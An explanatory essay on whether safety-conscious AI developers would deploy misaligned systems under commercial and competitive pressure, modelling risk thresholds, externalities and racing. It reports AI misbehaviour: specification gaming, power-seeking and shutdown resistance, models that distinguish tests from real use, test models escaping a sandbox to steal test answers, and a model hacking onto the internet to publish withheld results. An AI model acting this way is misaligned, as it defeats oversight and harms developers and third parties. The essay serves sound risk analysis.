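# Would safety-conscious developers deploy misaligned AI under economic and military pressure?

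## What does it mean to deploy a misaligned system, and who counts as safety-conscious?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. It has become pressing because companies now build agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Some researchers fear that a capable enough agent with the wrong aims would try to take power from the people who built it, and might succeed. A common reply is that no developer who cared about safety would release such a system. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "misaligned", "release" and "cared about safety" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

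### Misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, in at least some of the situations it will meet. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes misalignment from incompetence by comparing an employee who steals money from the company with one who gives a bad presentation. The thief may be very good at stealing, which makes him more harmful. Like the employee who presents badly, a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was still trying to do its job.

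*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a small, real case of misalignment. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to score highest by circling, crashing and catching fire instead of heading for the finish line. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally without doing what they were meant to achieve. Hadshar also describes goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns an aim that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it after release. She found strong evidence for specification gaming but only a few, disputed examples of goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation would be harder for a developer to catch, because nothing looks wrong before release.

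Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would never misbehave in this way on any input that physics allows, and practically aligned if it never does so on the inputs it actually receives. Practical alignment therefore depends partly on where people deploy the system, because that affects which situations it will meet. A model that is harmless as a proofreader could be misaligned as the manager of a bank's computers.

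Most misalignment does not threaten anyone's hold on power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms. People may get hurt, but the system is not trying to gain more than it already has. It would be power-seeking if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to remove it from the grid. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence that people did not intend the system to have. Carlsmith expects capable planning systems with bad aims to become power-seeking by default, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any aim. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence.

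The eventual outcome people fear is disempowerment, in which everyone, including the developer, permanently loses the ability to control or correct AI systems. If a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, it has lost nothing permanent. But if copies of a system were running on computers all over the world, and nobody could ever find and stop them all, people would have permanently lost control of it. Disempowerment doesn't require a single AI to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can even lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

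### Gradual, internal and unintended deployment

Deploying a system means moving it out of testing and into a position where it affects the world, as when a company opens a new chatbot to the public. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but says it is often a series of smaller decisions that each give the system a little more influence. OpenAI released its GPT-3 model this way, first to a few users and then through an interface that the company still controlled.

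Much deployment also happens inside AI companies, where customers cannot see it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect AI companies to use the most advanced systems internally first. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of its Claude Opus 4.6 model during late-stage training. Use of that model spread over time, so it is hard to say exactly when Anthropic deployed it.

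Using a model inside the company that built it is also deployment, and it can carry risks that a public release does not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that an internal research system might be able to run code on the company's servers and alter its production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. Companies also often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, so the least restrained version of a model may have the closest access to the systems used to build the next one. Stix and colleagues worry in particular about a company that unknowingly hands its research to a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals.

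Finally, a system can reach the outside world without anyone deciding that it should, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. In 2021 he had to describe this hypothetically, but in July 2026 the news outlet Transformer described a real instance in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated environment and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face, that held the test answers. Three years earlier, Hadshar had found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. This incident fits the definition because the models gained access nobody had meant them to have, although cheating on a test is very different from trying to take control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. If tests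 can go wrong like this, some of the risk people associate with release comes from the earlier decision to run the system at all.

### Why would anyone do it?

Carlsmith also uses aeroplanes, to ask why anyone would deploy an agent that will end up seeking power. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying after the first few crashes. Likewise, if nobody could give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we would expect the robot industry to struggle rather than robots to keep killing cats. Developers have plenty of reasons to avoid failures. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A large enough danger also threatens the decision-makers and their families, as a doomsday virus would threaten its makers.

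He accepts much of the argument. He agrees that systems that obviously misbehave are not useful, and he does not expect people to deploy them on purpose. He worries about a useful system that behaves well throughout testing. It might do so because testing has not produced the situation that would trigger its misbehavior, or because it has an aim it can better pursue once released and behaves well to get released, which an aircraft cannot do. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the same point in reply to people who trust the market to weed out bad systems, since buyers can only reject systems for faults they can see.

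The usefulness of a misaligned system then creates pressure to deploy it. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimps don't particularly want to help anyone and would take power if they got the chance, but they can also design vaccines and win elections. He suggests that it will be very hard to leave them in the laboratory when the next pandemic arrives.

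The analogy is persuasive about the temptation to deploy, but it depends on people having clever chimps and no clever, well-disposed ones. Whether AI developers will be in that position is an open question. Carlsmith himself gave only a 40% probability that practically aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, assuming that people can build such agents and have strong reasons to.

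### The decision, broken down

To see where the pressure falls, Carlsmith supposes that some decision-makers at a company or in a government have a system that is in fact misaligned. They can deploy it, or they can test further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the system is misaligned, and on what they expect to gain and lose in either case. He draws this as a diagram, which amounts to a short formula:

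value of deploying = (1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *M*

Here *p* is the probability they assign to misalignment, *A* is the net value they expect from deploying an aligned system, and *M* is the net value they expect from deploying a misaligned one. They deploy if the total exceeds the value of their best alternative. Carlsmith says that this is a toy model and that real decision-makers may not calculate anything like this. It still helps sort the considerations, which he lists roughly as follows.

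| Part of the decision | Factors |
|---|---|
| Belief about misalignment (*p*) | Effort spent gathering evidence; power of the available tests; how closely testing resembles real use; deception by the system; past experience with such problems; quality of the decision-makers' reasoning |
| Benefits if the system is aligned (in *A*) | Profit; power for themselves, their company or their country; solving social problems; prestige; the thrill of discovery; keeping up with a competitor; stopping someone else from deploying first |
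| Benefits even if it is misaligned (in *M*) | Short-term profit and usefulness; an expectation that failures will be rare, small or containable |
| Costs if it is misaligned (in *M*) | An unreliable product that sells badly; legal, regulatory and reputational damage; harm to themselves and people they love; harm to society |

It is easy to overlook that a misaligned system can still benefit its developer. A developer that expects ten profitable years before any trouble, or thinks its engineers will catch the trouble early, may not regard *M* as a disaster. Two of the benefits in the second row, keeping up and getting in first, also depend on what would happen if the developer didn't deploy, so a rival can change the developer's decision even if the system stays the same.

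### Knowing and mistaken deployment

Since *p* is a belief, it can be wrong, and two developers can deploy the same misaligned system with very different beliefs about it. Knowing deployment means deploying the system despite believing there is a substantial chance that it is misaligned, while mistaken deployment means deploying it believing that it is safe enough.

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an everyday example of someone knowingly deploying a misaligned system. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system to plan his business strategy, which would make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one. He probably buys it without hesitating, even though he suspects that if everybody does this, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He understands the danger, but it falls on people he does not much care about, so the system looks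 fine to him.

Concern for safety would change someone like Bob. It makes *M* worse, which affects the decision more when *p* is higher. Suppose a developer comes to regard losing control as ten times worse than it did before. This matters a lot if it thinks there is a 30% chance that its system is misaligned, but if it puts the chance at one in a million, it will deploy much as it would have done anyway. To prevent mistaken deployment, a concerned developer has to gather the evidence that would raise *p* before it decides. Even then, it may not find that evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly tell test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A conscientious developer might therefore run every test it has and still release a misaligned system in good faith.

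The claim that nobody who cares about safety would deploy a misaligned system is therefore about knowing deployment. It may be right about that, but a developer who cares about safety could still deploy a misaligned system by mistake.

Some cases are hard to classify. Carlsmith discusses designers who deploy a system even though they think it will probably seek power. He counts this behaviour as unintended, though clearly foreseen, and admits that the classification is not very principled. Other developers know that a model misbehaves but trust their safeguards to contain it. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer said that the company withdrew an unreleased model in 2026 after it hacked its way onto the internet and published results it had been told to keep private, then improved the safeguards and resumed using the model internally. Under the definitions here, that looks like knowing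 deployment. It is not obviously reckless, and how bad it is depends on how good the safeguards are.

### How much caution, and whose?

A safety-conscious developer is a firm or state that puts real weight on avoiding misalignment and would give something up to avoid it. The sacrifice could range from a week's delay to abandoning a product. A company can be willing to make one kind of sacrifice for safety and reluctant to make another. OpenAI withdrew that model even though its own researchers had been using it to speed up their work, but it took at least ten weeks to disclose the incident publicly.

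It also matters whose safety the developer has in mind. Even a selfish executive has a reason for caution, which is fear for themselves and their family. But Carlsmith points out that, as with carbon emissions, any single deployment may add only a little to the risk of catastrophe while the developer gets the profit. A partly selfish developer can accept far more risk than everyone else would accept on their own behalf.

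Carlsmith treats the decision-makers as a single agent for convenience, but in practice they differ in their beliefs and incentives. The researchers who read a model's outputs every day may hold a much higher *p* than the executives who see a summary. Investors can lose their stake, but they share in the gains from moving fast. Governments write the safety rules and may also want the most capable systems for themselves. Their rules so far leave a lot to the companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to file regular assessments of the risks from internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for the safety practices behind them, and legislators dropped a plan to make the assessments public after fierce opposition from companies. The decision to deploy therefore depends on how cautious the people with the authority to approve it are, and they may be much less cautious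 than the average person in their organisation.

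## Would the prospect of losing control deter a developer?

Suppose that one AI company is so far ahead that it can wait as long as it likes without losing anything to a rival. It has built a useful system that may be misaligned. A natural argument is that a company that understands the risks will keep the system in the laboratory out of self-interest, even if its managers are not especially good people. If the system failed, the company could lose customers and face lawsuits and regulation, and the managers could lose their own power.

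Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, made a hedged version of this argument in 2020. If AI advances gradually, he said, signs of trouble should appear well before the trouble becomes catastrophic, and then people "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing".

This differs from the claim that there is little danger in the first place. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that an intelligent agent need not become a ruthless conqueror. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, put his "P(doom)", his probability of an AI catastrophe, below 1% in a 2023 post that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites. A developer who agreed with them would fear its system less and be more willing to release it, so fear would not protect anyone if they were wrong.

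### What there is to fear

The commercial part of the argument works for failures that customers notice, but less well for a system that serves its owner for years and does its damage later, or to other people. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes an AI system that mines coal as aggressively as it can. The system might be very good for the coal company in the short term, but it would harm the owners along with everyone else if it eventually gained enough resources and control to mine to a destructive degree.

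Liability deters companies most strongly from medium-sized disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its value is no worse for its shareholders than one that barely bankrupts it. And if people permanently lost control of AI systems, there might no longer be courts to hold the company liable.

The fear of personal ruin or death is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith points out that it makes AI unlike carbon emissions, whose harm to the emitter is usually small and delayed. But people have often risked their lives for power, national strength, an ideology or a scientific discovery. He expects some to knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death or disempowerment for a big enough prize. One reviewer of his report, who was more optimistic than Carlsmith overall, wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*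 that the reasons people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed the reviewer's views more than any other part of the report.

### How low does the risk have to be?

Carlsmith's decision becomes simpler if the developer's only alternative is to scrap the system and get nothing. Call the gain from releasing a safe system *B* and the loss from releasing an unsafe one *C*, with *p* as before. The expected value of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*. This is above zero when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *C*), so the developer should go ahead if

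*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Only the ratio between the loss and the gain matters here. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for several ratios.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain (*C* ÷ *B*) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The highest risk a developer will accept falls as it cares more about keeping control, but reaches zero only if it considers losing control infinitely bad. A developer that considers losing control a thousand times as bad as success is good would still release a system if it estimated the risk at one in two thousand. That decision might be sensible if the estimate is right.

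However, a company with no rival can usually do better than scrap its system by spending another year on testing and repairs and then releasing a version it trusts. If *D* is the value of waiting, it should release the system now only if *p* is below (*B* − *D*) / (*B* + *C*). If the loss is ten times the gain and waiting a year would preserve 90% of the gain, the threshold drops from 9% to 0.9%. I expect deterrence to be strongest here, because the developer gives up so little by being careful. A rival would reduce the value of waiting.

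### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had a strong financial reason not to sell an unsafe aeroplane. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, cost it tens of billions of dollars, and the risk of such a loss was probably as strong a deterrent as any fine could be. Yet Boeing put the aircraft on the market, and airlines kept flying it for the four months between the crashes.

A possible loss affects a decision only in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer expects that a fatal design flaw would cost it $50 billion. If it thinks the chance of such a flaw is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million, which is trivial compared with the value of a new airliner. If it thinks the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $5 billion, and a long delay starts to look worthwhile. Doubling the penalty to $100 billion would raise the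 confident manufacturer's expected loss to only $10 million.

The same goes for losing control of an AI system, except that a company that had permanently lost control would be unable to use what it had learned, as Boeing did when it repaired the aircraft after the crashes.

### A one per cent chance

Even an accurate estimate of the risk may not stop someone from deploying a model. In Grace's example, a person must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They believe models will become a threat to humanity at some scale but are very unsure which, and they put the chance that this model is the dangerous one at only 1%. They value humanity's future a lot, though not ten times as much as their own career, and calling off the project would be a huge blow to that career.

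If the person values their career at 1 and humanity's future at 10, deploying the model has an expected gain of 0.99 (a 99% chance of keeping the career) and an expected loss of 0.1 (a 1% chance of losing the future). The two would be equal only if the person valued humanity's future at 99 times their career. Someone who valued it at 50 times their career, five times as much as in this example, would still deploy the model.

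Some people may value humanity's future at so few careers, even though most would surely give a much higher figure if asked outright. AI Impacts notes that people rarely give large parts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it, and that many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. The harm may also be decades away. If a person discounts future losses by 5% a year, a loss of 99 careers in thirty years counts for only about 23 careers today, and they will comfortably go ahead with deployment.

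The person will also face the same choice with the next model. If every new model carries a fresh 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them has been dangerous passes 50% at the sixty-ninth. Someone who values humanity's future as much as ten careers would refuse a 50% chance of ending it to save one career, but could still reach that level of risk by accepting 1% at a time. To avoid this, a developer has to decide in advance how much total risk to accept, rather than judge each model separately.

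### Whose gain and whose loss?

A person who protects their career gets most of the benefit, but everyone would share in the loss of humanity's future. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. Grace gives a more everyday example, in which a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad aims and that giving such systems money is gradually disempowering humanity. But one more payment hardly changes that, and hiring the AI saves the client $9,900.

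Externalities can make a developer's risk threshold very different from the one that would be best for everybody. Suppose the world's loss would be 1,000 times its gain, so that the highest risk worth taking is 0.1%. Suppose also that the developer collects a tenth of the gain and takes into account a thousandth of the loss. A thousandth is generous, since even a company of a thousand people makes up only about one eight-millionth of humanity. For the developer, the loss is then just ten times the gain, so its threshold is 9%, about ninety times the risk the world should want it to accept.

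A safety-conscious developer gives more weight to other people's losses, which lowers its threshold towards the social one. But a company could be more cautious than the public would like if a new system would mostly benefit patients and customers while the company took the blame for any accident. The level of the social threshold therefore matters, and two writers have argued that it could be surprisingly high.

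### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form the following year, imagines that society can choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that consumption per person grows by 10% in each of those years, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year also brings a small chance, δ, that the AI kills everyone. If *g* is the growth rate, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−δ*T*). Another year is worth it as long as

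δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000. The average American consumes around $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. It goes up as people get richer, because they have more to lose and get less out of each extra dollar. Eventually, it is best to stop.

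When to stop running the AI depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Log utility, a common assumption, means that each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. With log utility and a 1% yearly risk, it is worth running the AI until *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Jones called the result surprising in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

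The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, since 2% of 6 is already more than 10%. The answer also changes if the risk stays at 1% but extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast it loses value with a number called γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

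In a second model, society makes a single decision and faces the whole risk at once. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. This is the formula *B* / (*B* + *C*) again, where the loss *C* is the life people already have and the gain *B* is the improvement on it. Jones calculates this maximum for AI that brings 10% growth and for AI that brings infinite consumption immediately, each with today's death rate and with half that rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

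| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The lower two rows show that infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives, however, raise the threshold to between a quarter and a third, since people are then risking years of life to gain years of life.

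Jones also finds that rich people, such as those who run AI companies, should be more cautious than poor people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average has a *v* of 69. They should accept a yearly risk of no more than about 0.14% for 10% growth, while an average American should accept up to 1.7%. This would support the deterrence argument if executives wanted only money from AI, but many presumably also want other things, such as power, prestige or a cure for a disease.

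There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", and the best choice in his model changes from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it when the risk rises from 1% to 2%. Nobody can currently estimate the risk that precisely. He also leaves out spending on safety, and says it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases where his original table did not show it.

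A deeper objection is that, in Jones's models, a 10% chance that everybody dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same 10% chance of dying. Many people think the first is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. Jones acknowledges this and says it could lead to lower thresholds.

### Bostrom on people who are going to die anyway

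Although the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about AI, his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too, but superintelligence might cure ageing.

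His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence would leave people with only 60 years, the threshold is 33%.

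This reverses the personal part of the deterrence argument. The argument assumes that managers who are afraid of dying will hold back, but a manager who expects to die of old age may see the system as their best chance of survival. The effect is stronger for older people. Suppose that success would add 20 years to anyone's life. A person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25%, and a person with 15 years left should accept up to 57%. Bostrom likewise concludes that the old and the sick should prefer earlier launches than the young and healthy should.

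His argument depends heavily on whose interests count. He considers only people alive today, and says he has left the interests of possible future generations for later work. In 2003, he showed that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. With the same restriction, any earlier generation could have justified risking all of its descendants for a slim chance of escaping death.

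In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom can't escape responsibility for his conclusion by saying that it follows from only one moral viewpoint, because he chose to publish on that viewpoint first. One reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that ethics is complicated, so it can help to study one part at a time. That seems a fair defence of writing the paper, but it would be a poor defence of a developer who acted on the paper, because a real decision has to take everything into account at once.

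Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He suspects that if you offered an ordinary person a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think you were mad. This is a guess, but it is plausible that people care about more than their own expected years of life. Bostrom allows for love of one's family but thinks it roughly cancels out, because people would favour delay to protect their grandchildren and speed to save their parents.

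The other objection is that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, while a developer that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody without their consent. Häggström thinks that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. I think this is the most serious objection to using Bostrom's argument inside a company, because even if a 20% risk were worth taking for most people alive, that wouldn't entitle a few executives to take it on their behalf.

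People who run AI companies know about the argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026). His summary doesn't show that anyone has released a system because of the argument.

Bostrom is also less of an accelerationist than his 97% figure suggests, because that figure only compares launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting, the best choice depends on the starting risk and on how quickly safety work reduces it. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It is then best to wait more than nine years if the starting risk is 50%, about eight months if it is 20%, and not at all if it is 5%. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can work on the finished system, so he generally favours building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

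Some of the risks that remain after waiting are still alarming. In a version where people discount the future and get less out of each extra year of life, a developer that starts with a 50% risk and removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year should launch after about eight years, when the risk is still 21%. But a lone developer who accepted all of this would often have good reason to keep a finished system in the laboratory if it believed the risk was large and that waiting would reduce it. If it believed the risk was 1%, launching at once would be best in nearly all of Bostrom's basic cases.

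## How does a rival change the decision?

A developer with no rival can often delay a release, because it loses little by waiting and can use the time to make its system safer. Now suppose company A has a finished system and thinks that releasing it carries a 30% chance of disaster. Another year of safety work would greatly reduce that risk. But A also believes that company B will release a similar system within months, whatever A does. If B is going to expose everyone to the danger anyway, waiting seems to make people very little safer, and A would lose the market.

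AI Impacts points out that the replacement argument can persuade many people at once. Suppose many people are each deciding whether to use dangerous systems, and each expects the others to use enough of them to destroy humanity in the long run. Even someone who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone then has a reason to go ahead, because they expect that refusing would not prevent the outcome.

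A public-spirited version of the argument may appeal more to a safety-conscious developer. If A's system carries a 30% risk and B's carries 40%, and only the first system to arrive matters, the world is safer if A wins. Carlsmith mentions that developers might release systems below their own standards because they expect a competitor's system to be worse.

Both forms assume that A's release would replace B's. If B still released its system a few months later, A would have added a danger instead of replacing one. If A's system carries a 30% risk of disaster and B's an independent 40% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 58%, compared with 40% if A had stayed out. Both forms therefore require that B would release its system if A waited, and that A's going first would stop B or make B's system harmless.

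### An example with two developers

To compare A's options, we need to know how much A minds losing to B. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a team a value of 1 if it builds AI successfully and gives everybody 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high *e* even if it doesn't hate its rival.

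On this scale, the value of releasing a system is the chance that it causes no disaster. If A had no rival, it would wait until the risk had fallen to 5%, for a value of 0.95, rather than release its system now, for a value of 0.70.

Now suppose that B will release its own system at a 40% risk if A waits, and that A's enmity is 0.8. B has a 60% chance of success, but B's success is worth only 0.2 to A, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A therefore releases its system at once, even though the system is the same and A is no more confident in it.

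More generally, let *p* be the risk of A's system today and *q* the risk at which the rival will deploy. A should deploy if

1 − *p* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)

The table gives the highest risk that A would accept when its rival is going to deploy at 40%.

| Enmity (*e*) | Highest risk A would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 1 | 100% |

If the rival's system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and A has no enmity, A follows the public-spirited form of the argument and deploys only if its own system is safer. Any risk A accepts above 40% comes from its dislike of losing. At an enmity of 0.8, A would release a system with an 80% chance of causing a disaster to beat the rival, which doubles the danger for everyone else. A developer that says it has to deploy because its rival is reckless may be sincere, but it would also have a motive to deploy if it were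 the reckless one.

A's opinion of B matters too. Even with no enmity, A would accept a 60% risk if it believed that B was about to deploy at a 60% risk. B may think equally badly of A, and then each company uses its low opinion of the other to excuse taking more risk. Governments can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

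### Would the rival stop as well?

So far, B has gone ahead whatever A does, but B might be hurrying only because A is, and might pause if A did. Let *r* be the chance that B also pauses, and suppose that A can then finish its safety work and still release first, at a 5% risk. Waiting is now worth 0.95*r* + 0.12(1 − *r*), which exceeds 0.70 if *r* is above about 70%. If A had no enmity, a 29% chance would be enough.

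It is harder to get several rivals to stop than one. If A has three rivals who decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to stop for there to be a 70% chance that all three do. The reviewer of Carlsmith's report whose comments Open Philanthropy published made a similar point about deployment in general. The more groups make their own decisions, the more likely it is that one of them has misjudged the risk or has extreme preferences.

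The 70% figure also makes pausing look better because it is based on A keeping its lead. Suppose instead that B uses the pause to catch up, so that each company has an even chance of releasing first once the risk is down to 5%. The pause is worth only 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57 to A. Releasing now is worth 0.70, so A would prefer to do that even if it were certain that B would stop.

The problem looks different again if the companies are level from the start. Suppose each can rush, with a 30% risk, or wait until the risk is 5%. If only one of them rushes, it wins. If they do the same thing, each is equally likely to win. These are the values to A:

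| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A if *e* is 0.8 | Value to A if *e* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Rush | Wait | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Wait | Rush | 0.14 | 0.42 |

With an enmity of 0.8, A and B each do better by rushing, whatever the other does. They both end up with 0.42, when they could have had 0.57 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With an enmity of 0.4, each should rush only if it expects the other to, so both can wait if they trust each other. The prisoner's dilemma begins at an enmity of about 0.53.

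Writers who disagree about whether a race is inevitable often disagree about which of these games the developers are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that rivals will drive alignment down to the lowest workable level. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Since that formula leaves out disaster, it is not surprising that countries race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes disaster and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage and has the same effect as enmity. Which game competing developers are in depends on how bad losing would be compared with a disaster.

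*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while they were at OpenAI, lists five things that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. It helps if they trust each other, if they all gain a lot from cooperating, if a company that cooperates alone loses little, if a company that cheats gains little, and if everyone suffers when nobody cooperates. The table contains all of these except trust. At an enmity of 0.8, for example, a company that cheats gains 0.13 and a company that waits alone loses 0.43. Reducing enmity to 0.4 improves all four, and a company that cheats then loses 0.06.

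Reducing enmity is therefore an obvious way to try to slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to study one proposal, a commitment by AI companies to share any exceptionally large profits. If such a clause lowered A's enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, the highest risk A would accept against a rival deploying at 40% risk would fall from 88% to 64%, which is still high.

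### How racing teams choose their own risk

The example takes the 30% and 40% risks as given, but in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses how much risk to take. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

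For instance, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.6 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. How often this can happen depends on *µ*. If *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. If *µ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

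Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. With an enmity *e* of 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses 75% safety, but one that is ahead by only 0.2 chooses 25% and goes ahead with a 75% chance of disaster.

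At the opposite extreme, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The reduction also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is *µ*/(*en*).

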